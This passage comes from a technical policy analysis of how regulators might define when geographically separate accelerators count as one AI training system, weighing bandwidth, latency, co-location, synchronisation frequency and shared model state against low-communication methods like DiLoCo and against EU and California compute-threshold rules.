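Weights and backups usually flow in one direction, whereas sites that train together both send and receive. A bandwidth or latency threshold ignores direction, and even direction wouldn't be enough to identify joint training, because two sites that back up each other's work also have heavy traffic both ways. Telling these cases apart requires examining the traffic more closely.

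### A threshold scaled to computing power

A fixed bandwidth threshold also fails to account for the size of a site, even though a training run's traffic grows with the computing power it uses.

| H100-equivalents at each site | Synchronous, dense model | Local updates, dense model | Local updates, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 6,000 | 1,600 | 4 | 72 |
| 60,000 | 16,000 | 40 | 720 |

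*Average Gbit/s per site for two sites, each processing 4 million tokens per step. Local updates use H = 100 and 4 bits per parameter.*

Local-update training of the dense model needs far less than 25 Gbit/s at 600 H100-equivalents but more than that at 60,000. At 60,000, the sparse model exceeds every threshold in the first table. Yet fully synchronous training between two sites of 60 H100-equivalents needs only 16 Gbit/s, which is below all three published thresholds.

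A simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the same result for a model with 5 billion parameters at two data centres. When each step took five seconds instead of one, the bandwidth for 95 per cent utilisation fell from 113 to 23 Gbit/s with data-parallel training and from 0.49 to 0.10 with 4-bit updates. (The figures for 4-bit updates are probably too low, like those for eight data centres, but the fivefold drop is what one would expect.)

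A rule could allow for this by dividing a site's traffic by its computing power. For a model with N parameters, the number of bits that each of two sites sends per operation follows from two quantities:

bits sent per exchange = N × b ÷ c

operations between exchanges = 6 × N × T × H

Here b is 16 bits, c is the compression ratio, T is the number of tokens that a site processes per step and H is the synchronisation interval. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Dividing the first line by the second gives

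bits per operation = b ÷ (6 × c × H × T)

N appears in both lines and cancels, so a regulator applying this ratio would not need to know the model's size. When more than two sites use an all-reduce, the ratio must be multiplied by 2(M − 1)/M, which is always less than 2.

In the example, synchronous training has c and H both equal to 1, so the ratio is 16 ÷ (6 × 4 million), or one bit for every 1.5 million operations. At 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second, the site sends 160 Gbit/s, as before. With H = 100 and c = 4, it sends one bit for every 600 million operations, or 0.4 Gbit/s.

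Mixture-of-experts models, the sparse models of the earlier sections, need a correction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a sparsity factor E, the total number of parameters divided by the number that process a given token. The operations between exchanges fall to 6 × (N ÷ E) × T × H while the bits sent stay the same, so

bits per operation = E × b ÷ (6 × c × H × T)

With E = 18, the ratio is 18 times that of a dense model. N still cancels, but a regulator would have to either know E or set the threshold for dense models and accept that it is stricter for sparse ones.

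### Why the operator still controls the ratio

The remaining terms, T, H and c, are settings in the developer's software. Developers choose them to save time or money, whether or not a rule exists, and nobody can determine them by inspecting the hardware.

Larger batches raise T. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, DiLoCo with two replicas was more accurate than data-parallel training at larger batch sizes, even for small models. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so developers have a reason to use large batches even over a fast network.

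H and c also vary widely. Their product was 96 for Decoupled DiLoCo and roughly 2,200 for Covenant-72B. If T were the same for both, a threshold just low enough to catch the first method would be more than 20 times too high to catch the second. Developers cannot raise H and c indefinitely, but nobody has established the limits for the largest models, and each new method has moved them.

The ratio also fails to separate joint training from copying:

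| | Operations per bit |
|---|---|
| Synchronous training, sparse model | 83,000 |
| Synchronous training, dense model | 1.5 million |
| Local updates, sparse model | 33 million |
| Covenant-72B, per bit that a participant sent | About 320 million |
| Local updates, dense model | 600 million |
| Hourly weights, measured at the sending site | 540 million |
| Hourly weights, measured at a receiving server with eight H100s | 7 million |

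*Fewer operations per bit mean heavier traffic for the computing power. The site and the server both run at 40 per cent of their peak.*

A rule that counts the dense model's local updates as joint training must cover everything up to 600 million operations per bit, which includes both kinds of hourly copying. The small server has little computing power but receives the same 200 gigabytes, so by this measure it is more than 80 times as tightly coupled as the two sites that train together. A fixed threshold at least treats both kinds of copying alike.

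Using the ratio of traffic to computing power is also circular. To calculate it, a regulator first has to decide which accelerators to count, which is what a coupling criterion is supposed to determine. If half of a site's accelerators take part in a joint run and the other half serve customers, counting all of them halves the ratio.

### Latency

A latency threshold would count accelerators as one system if messages between them arrive quickly enough. This works for tensor parallelism, but other forms of joint training tolerate much longer delays, so a threshold that covers them has to be loose.

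Two sites with a round trip of 1 millisecond over fibre are at most 100 km apart. A 1-millisecond limit would group all the data centres in a metropolitan area, along with all their customers, but would exclude NVIDIA's trial between Chicago and Ashburn, where the round trip took 21 milliseconds. A 25-millisecond limit would include the trial, but also many unrelated computers within several hundred kilometres of each other. To include a run split between the United States and Australia, the limit would have to be around 200 milliseconds, which would also include much of the connected world.

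With local updates, a latency threshold is not enough to define the boundary of joint training. Streaming DiLoCo works with updates that arrive five steps late. If each step takes 10 seconds, that delay is 50 seconds, in which a signal in optical fibre could circle the Earth 250 times, so no two places on Earth are too far apart for such a run.

Latency constrains the largest training runs because a run consists of many steps that must happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that latency would begin to waste computing time in a three-month run of about 10^30 operations, assuming specialised fast links between servers. That is about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so this limit does not help classify today's runs.

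No signal travels faster than light, so a device that answers a message within 1 millisecond must be within 150 km of the sender. A slow answer doesn't show that the device is far away, since it may have waited before replying. Inspectors could therefore use latency to confirm that two accelerators are close together, but not to show that two distant sites are working separately.

### Co-location

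Requiring co-location makes the same errors as a very strict latency limit. It misses runs that span several sites, which are likely to become more common. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A single location can seldom supply that much, so developers have a strong reason to use several. Kryś and colleagues also expect unused optical fibre across the United States to help large companies connect their sites.

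The locations of accelerators are still useful for finding and counting them. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 H100-equivalents. Their draft would monitor all the accelerators in a declared facility, whoever uses them, so it can work without establishing which ones are training together.

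### Installed capacity or actual use

The first table treats each threshold as a limit on a link's capacity. A limit on actual use would make different mistakes.

Two companies with 10 Gbit/s internet service exceed a capacity limit of 0.3 Gbit/s even if they have never exchanged a file. A limit of 0.3 Gbit/s on actual use would exclude them and still include the joint run at 0.4 Gbit/s, but it would also include the hourly copying.

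Whether a run exceeds a traffic threshold would also depend on the measuring period, because the same run can send its updates in bursts of 40 Gbit/s or at a steady 0.4 Gbit/s. A limit on peak traffic might detect the run only if it sends bursts. Traffic can also change from day to day, whereas a faster link usually requires new equipment or a new contract.

Regulators can limit the accelerators' capacity instead of the link's. Each site in a DiLoCo run must hold a complete replica of the model, so a cap on a site's memory restricts the size of the model it can train. Synchronizing less often or sending smaller updates does not loosen this restriction. Scher and colleagues included memory in their limit of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes) to prevent illicit distributed training.

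*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the permitted size of those clusters, but tracking would then become harder and more intrusive. The paper also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though competent adversaries might be able to evade detection. Caps on memory and cluster size leave less computing power unmonitored. This makes it less important to identify which accelerators are training together, though the caps do not themselves identify them.

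### The case for keeping a threshold

A threshold of about 100 Gbit/s still identifies accelerators that could work closely together. Tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism and synchronous data parallelism at sites of the example's size all need more bandwidth than this. Accelerators with such links can use almost any known training method, including the ones whose results developers understand best. Fast links are a reasonable criterion for a rule meant to find the most capable systems, even though some of the systems it finds will belong to several unrelated customers.

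Capacity is also easier to inspect than any other property discussed here except location and the number of accelerators. And operators know before they build a cluster whether the rule will apply to it.

The third argument concerns the burden on developers. A developer who has to stay below a threshold must give up synchronous training, change the software and perhaps accept a somewhat worse model. This burden depends on the number of sites and the speed of their links. The penalty was severe for eight replicas at 100 Mbit/s in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, but small for two replicas at 1 Gbit/s. Douillard and colleagues estimate that training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with synchronous training, compared with 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss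 as synchronous training. A threshold therefore burdens volunteers with many small, slow sites most, while a company with a few large data centres, usually the main target of such rules, can adapt with only a modest penalty.

Recent assessments are sceptical for much the same reason. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that bandwidth limits are a weak safeguard against large distributed training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical proposals, cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable". That warning relies on research showing that training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so it is not independent of the experiments described earlier.

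The same review discusses a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over the whole infrastructure. The lower rows of the first table support him on networks, because a threshold low enough to catch local-update training also covers much of the internet. His objection is weaker against rules about the accelerators themselves, which are far fewer than internet connections and easier to trace. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* mostly recommends countermeasures that focus on accelerators: memory and compute thresholds for clusters, chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

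## Can the frequency of synchronisation define joint training?

Synchronisation frequency measures how often each site changes the model the other is training, whereas a fast link shows only that the two could train together. An exchange here is a transfer of gradients, pseudo-gradients or parameters that changes the model the receiving site then trains. Hourly copies of weights to a site that only serves customers are not exchanges, so this criterion separates joint training from ordinary copying, which a bandwidth threshold cannot do.

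### Steps, hours or operations

A regulator could write the criterion in three ways. Two sites would form one training system if they exchange updates:

- at least once every so many training steps
- at least once every so many hours
- before either has performed more than so many operations since the last exchange

The three versions can give different results for the same run. In the running example, each step takes 10 seconds and uses 2.4 × 10^18 operations at each site. With H = 100, the sites exchange updates every 17 minutes, after 2.4 × 10^20 operations each. Suppose the limits are 100 steps, 20 minutes and 3 × 10^20 operations.

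| Change to the example | Steps between exchanges | Time | Operations per site | One system under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17 min | 2.4 × 10^20 | All three limits |
| Accelerators half as fast | 100 | 33 min | 2.4 × 10^20 | Steps, operations |
| Twice as much text per step | 100 | 33 min | 4.8 × 10^20 | Steps |
| A quarter of the text per step, H = 400 | 400 | 17 min | 2.4 × 10^20 | Time, operations |
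| Ten times the parameters and the accelerators | 100 | 17 min | 2.4 × 10^21 | Steps, time |

The step limit is the easiest to avoid. A developer can divide each batch into four and take four times as many steps between exchanges. The accelerators then process the same text between exchanges and send the same traffic, but no longer meet the criterion.

Real runs differ just as much. Covenant-72B's participants took 20 minutes to complete the 30 steps between exchanges of updates. The simulations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* assume 0.8 seconds per step for a model with 10 billion parameters, so 100 steps take 80 seconds. Compared with such a run at H = 100, Covenant-72B exchanged updates more than three times as often per step but one-fifteenth as often per minute.

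A limit on operations comes closest to measuring how much training a site does alone, which is what a regulator would want to know. But a larger model needs more operations for every step, so a fixed limit would exclude the largest runs first. The regulator could instead express the limit as a share of the whole run (1/2,500 in the unchanged example), but nobody knows the total number of operations until training ends.

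### From every step to a single merge

The longest possible interval is the whole run, after which a developer averages the replicas' parameters once.

Averaging models just once, after training, can work well for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *lo-fi*, fine-tuned an image classifier on four servers that never communicated, then averaged the four results. The merged model classified 86.00 per cent of test images correctly, against 85.96 per cent for a model whose servers had exchanged gradients at every step. An individual server's model reached 85.66 per cent, so merging could add little on this task. The method also matched synchronous fine-tuning for language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In those experiments each server carried out a completely independent run, which required no information about how many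 others there were.

The decision to merge models can even come after training. *Model soups* (2022) averaged the weights of several fine-tuning runs with different settings, where a developer would normally keep the best run and discard the rest. One variant added a model to the average only if that improved accuracy on held-out data, so whether a run contributed to the final model depended on a test done after all the accelerators had finished.

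*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) applied the idea to a larger part of training. In an initial seed phase, all the accelerators train one language model together. The developer then copies this model several times and trains each copy on a different kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing, with no communication between the copies. Afterwards, the developer can combine the predictions of these "experts" or average their parameters into one model.

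When half of the computation was spent on the seed phase, the combined predictions of eight experts with 1.3 billion parameters each had an average perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, which have 10.4 billion parameters in total, though averaged models also beat the standard one. Specialisation was essential, as the combined experts did not perform well when Li and colleagues divided the text at random, which is how DiLoCo usually divides it.

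Developers can repeat the cycle, starting new experts from averages of the old ones. Li and colleagues trained 64 experts in four such rounds, which resembles DiLoCo with an extremely long interval between synchronisations. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) instead combines the separately trained experts into one sparse model and fine-tunes the whole model, so ordinary joint training follows a long period without any exchange.

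| H | Exchanges in the example's 250,000 steps | Time between exchanges | Where developers have used something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 10 seconds | Synchronous training |
| 30 | About 8,300 | 5 minutes | Covenant-72B |
| 100 | 2,500 | 17 minutes | INTELLECT-1 |
| 500 | 500 | 83 minutes | Most of the original DiLoCo experiments |
| 2,000 | 125 | 5.6 hours | The longest interval in those experiments |
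| 62,500 | 4 | 7 days | Four rounds of branch-train-merge |
| 250,000 | 1 | 29 days | A single merge at the end |

### Is there an interval at which quality collapses?

The experiments mostly show quality declining gradually as the synchronisation interval grows, though the steepness of the decline differs between them. If quality instead fell abruptly beyond some interval, a regulator could set the limit there, since developers would have little reason to exceed it.

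In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* tested values of H from 1 to 300. DiLoCo did worst at H = 1. From H = 5 upwards, the loss rose slowly as H increased, and it rose more slowly for larger models. The paper concludes that large models can synchronise quite infrequently.

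In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, by contrast, lengthening the interval to 1,000 steps had only a small effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The large loss of quality described earlier for eight replicas was already evident at H = 500, where perplexity was 22 per cent higher than at H = 100.

The two results may be compatible, because the sweep with the encouraging trend only tested intervals up to 300 steps. Larger models might tolerate intervals of a few hundred steps better than small models do, but tolerate intervals of 1,000 steps worse. The length of the run could matter too, since a short run with a long interval leaves few exchanges in which to correct the drift. *DES-LOC* (2025) found that quality fell sharply when replicas exchanged their parameters too rarely, although exchanging the optimiser's running averages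 less often usually did little harm. But no single value of H marks the point where quality collapses across these studies. A limit of 1,000 steps would cover all the large local-update runs described so far and make avoidance harder for some developers. That would be a policy choice based on current methods, and better methods could make it obsolete.

### A break that depends on when the copies separate

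Research on averaging models has found a clearer boundary, but not at any particular synchronisation interval. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that when two models are trained separately from random starting points, the loss usually rises steeply in the middle of the straight line between their parameters. The average of the two models lies at the midpoint of this line, so it usually does not work even though both models do.

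The outcome changes if the models share the beginning of their training. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) puts the necessary shared phase at around 10 per cent of the run. Two copies that separate after that and see the remaining data in different orders can still have a straight line of low loss between them when training ends. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the effect with small image classifiers and also found that the shared phase could be fairly short. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the seed phase in branch-train-merge is important for averaging the experts.

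In the running example, 10 per cent of training is 25,000 steps, or about three days. If the rule carried over to large language models, the sites could work separately for the remaining 26 days and still produce models that can be averaged without a large loss. But most of the evidence for the 10 per cent figure comes from much smaller models, and a usable average may not be as good as a model trained jointly throughout.

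The boundary would also be a poor coupling criterion. If two companies fine-tune the same openly published model, their versions share all of its earlier training, so they might average well even if the companies have never been in contact. Models trained from separate starts may also be mergeable. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* notes that reordering one model's internal units to match the other's can remove most of the barrier.

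### Runs without a single interval

In asynchronous training, sites contribute whenever they are ready. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia et al., 2024) studies a version in which a central server applies each worker's update as soon as it arrives. Suppose site B in the running example has accelerators half as fast as site A's, and each site sends an update every 100 steps. A then contributes every 17 minutes and B every 33. A 20-minute limit between updates would include A and exclude B, even though B is the only site A is training with.

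Liu and colleagues also let the number of local steps depend on a worker's speed. If B takes 50 steps while A takes 100, both contribute every 17 minutes, but their intervals now differ in steps.

Other methods have no single synchronisation interval. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* synchronises a fragment of the model at every step, but any given parameter only once every 24 steps. *DES-LOC* uses separate intervals for the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. *AutoLoCo* (2026) changes the interval during the run and communicates 27 per cent less than DiLoCo in pretraining. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), workers exchange updates with one or two randomly chosen peers. If eight workers pair off at random every 100 steps, a given pair meets on average once every 700 steps, though one worker's changes can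 reach the other sooner through the other workers.

Even if a rule counted exchanges of any part of the model, including those made through intermediaries, it would still have to specify how regular the exchanges must be. If every gap between exchanges has to be shorter than the limit, one long pause exempts a run. If only one gap has to be shorter, two sites that exchange updates twice in an hour and never again count as one system.

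### Staleness as a substitute

Staleness measures how outdated an update is when it arrives. *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (2015) describes workers whose gradients come from parameters several steps behind the latest ones. With a central server that numbers each version of the shared model,

staleness = version when the update arrives − version from which the site started

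Suppose A and B both start from version 0. A's first two updates create version 1 at 17 minutes and version 2 at 33 minutes. B's first update arrives just afterwards. It was computed from version 0 but is applied to version 2, so its staleness is 2, while A's updates have a staleness of 0. *HeLoCo* (2026) describes the same asymmetry between fast and slow workers.

Staleness is defined even when sites have no common synchronisation interval, so a regulator might count sites as one system if their updates are no more than a few versions old. But this measure fails at the easier task of ranking synchronous runs by how often they synchronise. When all sites start from the same version and wait for one another, staleness is zero whether they exchange updates every step, every 2,000 steps or once at the end.

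Staleness also rises with the number of participants. With N equally fast processors, ordinary asynchronous training gives a staleness of N − 1, according to *Making Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent Work for Transformers* (2019). Four GPUs in one server would therefore have a staleness of 3, while two sites on different continents would have a staleness of only 1. Asynchronous pipeline parallelism, the subject of *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026), also produces gradients that are one step old, and can do so inside a single cluster.

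Low staleness does not identify the sites that matter most to the model either. In the 2019 experiments, a staleness of 3 stopped a translation model from learning anything when the researchers doubled their usual learning rate. But *DORA* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, allows samples up to three versions old. On problems of equal difficulty, samples one version old were as accurate as fresh ones. Their overall accuracy was lower, at 55.6 per cent compared with 58.9, because harder problems take longer to answer and so are more often unfinished when the model is updated. A definition based on a staleness limit would also include the machines that generate these samples.

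Developers use staleness to decide how much to trust a late update. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that divides an update's weight by the square root of one plus its staleness, so an update three versions old counts half. They also tried discarding updates more than ten versions old. Neither rule helped much, but in both, staleness describes a single contribution to a run whose members the developer already knows.

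### Who can know the interval

The training software is the best source for the synchronisation interval, because it counts the steps and starts the exchanges. A regulator could ask for the configuration file, but a run does not always match its settings. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports a related case from reinforcement learning, in which a threshold of eight limited the amount of outstanding work without strictly limiting the measured staleness of each sample.

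Logs are better evidence. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps an "event tape" that records every worker's progress, failures and token counts at each local step. It also records a vector clock, which lists for each worker its own step and the latest step reported to it for every other worker. An inspector could use these lists to work out when each learner last received anything that reflected another learner's work.

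The Decoupled DiLoCo Team designed the tape for debugging, and replaying it reproduces the training run bit for bit. A replay could in principle also help an inspector, because if a developer deleted an exchange from the tape, replaying that part of the run should produce different parameters from those the developer saved. The inspector would need the data, the code, suitable hardware and saved parameters that the developer had not altered.

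A network card can record the time, size and destination of messages, but it can't identify training steps. If the sites send fragments continuously, the traffic has no pauses from which to infer H. Transfers off the accelerator may not reveal H either. In Google's system, the software copies each learner's updated model to CPU memory after every step, and fragments travel to other sites from there. A signed record of transfers off the accelerator would therefore show a copy at every step, however rarely the sites exchanged anything.

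Attesting the interval would require certifying which program ran, every occasion on which outside data changed the model, and the steps, time or operations between those occasions. Time is probably the simplest to certify, since it needs only a trustworthy clock. Counting operations requires a protected counter on every accelerator, and counting steps requires trust in the developer's software.

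A developer who wants two sites to count as separate also has to prove that no unrecorded exchange took place. Under a 20-minute limit, the proof has to leave no gap in which an exchange could go unrecorded. To rule out a single merge, it would have to cover the whole run and whatever the developer does with the models afterwards.

### How long a site can carry on alone

Frequency is a good measure of how tightly sites depend on each other while they train. If the link in the running example fails during synchronous training, both sites have to stop within 10 seconds or their copies of the model start to diverge. With H = 100, they can work for up to 17 minutes before they miss an exchange. An expert in branch-train-merge can finish its training without the link. An inspector who wants to know how quickly an interruption would affect a run, or how closely the sites have to coordinate, would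 learn more from the interval between synchronisations than from the speed of the link.

We cannot use the interval between exchanges to determine how few are too few for joint training. Two sites that exchange updates 2,500 times can end with a single model that contains the work of both, and so can two sites whose models a developer averages once. A frequency limit separates these cases only because someone chose a number between them. Before the merge, the second pair looks the same as two unrelated runs.

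## Can shared model state define joint training?

Under a definition based on shared model state, two accelerators train together if, during one run, the parameters on one come to depend on updates computed on the other. This definition needs no minimum frequency, so a regulator does not have to pick a number of exchanges between one and 2,500, but still has to decide when a run begins and ends and whether supplying data counts as training together.

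### Tracing where parameters came from

A graph can show the dependence. Each point stands for the parameters a site holds after one step, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a site used the first to calculate the second. If the two sites in the running example train separately, the graph is two unconnected chains. If they exchange updates after step 100, arrows also run between the chains, and following the arrows back from site A's latest parameters then leads to work that site B did.

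Moving site B to another continent doesn't change which model states depend on which. A slower link only delays the exchange of updates. Raising H makes exchanges less frequent, but a single exchange is enough to connect the sites' sequences of model states. Compression doesn't disconnect them either, because a 4-bit version of B's update still changes A's parameters.

Taken literally, however, the definition is too broad. If site A sends hourly copies of its weights to a site that only serves customers, the parameters at the second site depend on A's updates. To exclude the serving site, the definition has to group accelerators by what they contribute, so that two accelerators belong to one system if both compute updates that shape the same parameters. An inspector would start from a model, trace back through the updates that produced its parameters, and list every accelerator that computed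 one. The list would omit the serving site because it computes no updates. This version also covers training runs that are merged only once, at the end, but it can't identify them as one system until the merge has happened.

### Hard cases

In some runs, the sites don't communicate directly, but each sends its updates to a parameter server, a central program like the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo. Kryś and colleagues contrast this layout with peer-to-peer training, in which the machines coordinate directly. Both layouts connect the sites, because one site's update changes the parameters that another loads next. The server may have no accelerators, so an inspector has to trace paths through ordinary processors and storage. However, two customers who keep unrelated models on one server remain separate, because neither model's parameters depend on the other's.

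Pipeline parallelism is a harder test because the sites hold different layers and have no parameters in common. Under a rule that requires copies of the same weights, they would count as two incomplete models. But training at one site still depends on the other's parameters, because the site with the later layers uses its current parameters to calculate the gradients it sends back. From the second step onwards, those gradients reflect that site's earlier updates.

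In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) describe a system in which unreliable machines form temporary, random pipelines and regroup when one fails. They used it to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, many of them shared between layers, over a slow network with less than 200 Mbit/s of bandwidth. Two machines may work together only briefly or never, but each one's updates still reach the other through the rest of the network.

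Reinforcement learning needs an extra rule because the machines that generate attempts at tasks compute no gradients. Counting only the accelerators that compute updates would leave out about four-fifths of the computing power behind INTELLECT-2. A regulator could also count any machine that receives a run's parameters and returns data on which the same run trains. This would exclude a server that only answers customers, which also receives parameters and produces text but doesn't send that text back into the run.

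That rule is awkward for a company that keeps training its chatbot on conversations with customers. Its servers receive the latest parameters and return text, just as the generators do. They count as part of the run if the company updates the chatbot every night, even though they mainly serve customers, but not if the company saves the conversations for a later model.

A model trained on a teacher model's output has no such loop as long as the teacher stays fixed. The student's parameters depend on the teacher's training, because a different teacher would have produced different text. But a definition that counted this dependence as joint training would have no natural limit. Much of the web now contains text from chatbots, so every cluster that trained a model on recent web pages would count as training jointly with the clusters that trained those chatbots.

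Two firms that fine-tune the same public model should count as training together only if they later combine their models or exchange updates. Each firm's parameters depend on the original developer's updates, but neither firm's updates reach the other's model until then. Treating a shared starting model as sufficient would place everyone who fine-tunes a popular open model in one worldwide training system.

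### A start, an end and a rule for data

The two firms count as separate only if a run is defined as starting when a firm loads the public model. But if a run can start from any saved model, a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. He proposes that every run start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce using a known generator and a short seed.

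Fine-tuning cannot start that way, so a rule would also have to allow published models as starting points. That exception needs a limit, or a developer could publish a half-trained model and call the second half a new run. One solution is to exclude the earlier computation only if an independent organisation did it.

The end of a run matters most when sites work one after the other. Suppose site A trains the 100-billion-parameter model alone for 29 days and sends it to site B, which trains it for another 29 days while A works on something else. Both sites contributed to the final model, so a limit on total operations should include both. But a treaty that requires inspection of any system larger than 1,000 H100-equivalents is meant to cover hardware working at the same time, and this run never used more than 600 at once. For such a treaty, the rule needs a period within which both sites must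 contribute. A regulator would have to choose its length, as with a synchronisation interval, although a period of several months would be harder to evade than one of 20 minutes.

Exempting all data would create a loophole. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe an attack in which someone who knows a model's current parameters constructs training examples that push the next update in a chosen direction. A hidden site could in principle encode its updates in such examples and call them data. The attack is a way to fake training records, and it would probably be a very inefficient way to train a large model. Still, a sensible exemption would cover data from outside the run, such as text from a fixed teacher model, and exclude data made with the run's own parameters.

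### Laws that count computation per model

The European Union and California already have laws that set computing thresholds by model rather than by machine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the SB 53 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

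Neither threshold depends on where the accelerators are or what connects them. The two sites in the running example perform 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^24, operations on their model. That total is the same whether they exchange updates 250,000 times or once, and dividing the run among several cloud providers doesn't lower it.

The developer normally knows which accelerators it used, so an honest developer can comply without a coupling criterion. But a per-model total can't replace a limit on hardware. An inspector can't use it to decide which data centres to visit, and until training starts, the total is zero even for a group of accelerators large enough to train a prohibited model.

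### Which operations count towards the total

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) address the start, the end and the treatment of data. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

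For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. A provider that combines the weights of several models should add up the computation that went into all of them, so the total includes computation from every site that helped train the original models.

The computation used to generate synthetic data counts if the data are not publicly accessible, even for samples that the provider discards. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the computation for all 100. This wording fits the attempts generated in reinforcement learning, so INTELLECT-2's generating machines would count even though they compute no gradients.

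The Commission does not count the computation used to train a teacher model towards the student's total. Suppose the model in the running example is the teacher and generates 500 billion tokens of private text for a smaller student. At two operations per parameter per token, the student's total includes the 10^23 operations used to generate the text but none of the 1.2 × 10^24 used to train the teacher. The Commission also leaves out evaluations, the training of reward models (which score attempts in reinforcement learning), and failed experiments that developers learned from but whose results they discarded.

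The exemption for public synthetic data looks easy to exploit. The European Commission justifies it by saying that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which is a fair reason when a provider collects the data from the web. But the wording doesn't distinguish text that somebody else published from text that the provider generated and published itself. A provider might therefore argue that it can exclude the compute used to generate data from its total by putting the data online.

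A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 4 × 10^23 operations, or about 670 billion more tokens of training. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the two firms in the earlier example would usually not become providers.

| Case | Shared-state definition | European Commission's cumulative total |
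|---|---|---|
| Sites that update one model through a parameter server | One system | Includes both sites |
| Pipeline stages with different layers | One system | Includes both sites |
| Machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning | One system, if the rule covers data made with the run's own parameters | Includes them if the data are private |
| A fixed teacher that writes text for another model | Separate | Includes writing private text but not training the teacher |
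| Two firms that fine-tune one public model | Separate | No joint total for the two firms |
| Two models that a developer merges | One system, in retrospect | Includes both models |

*The shared-state column groups accelerators by contribution and treats a published model as a new start.*

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Measuring Training Compute* that developers should leave out discarded versions of a model when counting training compute, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. This matches the graph, where a discarded version has no path to the final parameters. But a developer who trains ten versions and keeps the best has used all ten to make the choice, and under this rule would report only a tenth of the computation.

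In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend an "inclusionary-by-default" approach, under which providers would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, apart from specific exclusions. They warn that synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from games or tasks it plays against itself, make training harder to distinguish from use. Any rule for data-only contributions will therefore need regular revision.

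### Checkpoint hashes and training transcripts

A regulator who doubts a developer's account needs evidence of what the accelerators computed. Shavit's 2023 proposal would obtain it in four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the copy. Changing even one bit of the copy would change the hash.
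2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints.
3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript that explains each hash.
4. The inspector re-runs a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results with the ones the developer saved.

The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just in time.

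Hashes alone can reveal some joint training. If chips at two sites hold the same part of a model and produce the same hash late in training, they almost certainly hold the same model. Different hashes are weak evidence that the sites are training separately, because replicas that take local steps are identical only just after an exchange. Their hashes would differ for most of the run even if the sites were training one model.

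Partial re-execution is more informative. Choi and colleagues measure how closely a re-run reproduces a segment with

error = distance between re-run and saved end points ÷ average distance of the two end points from the start

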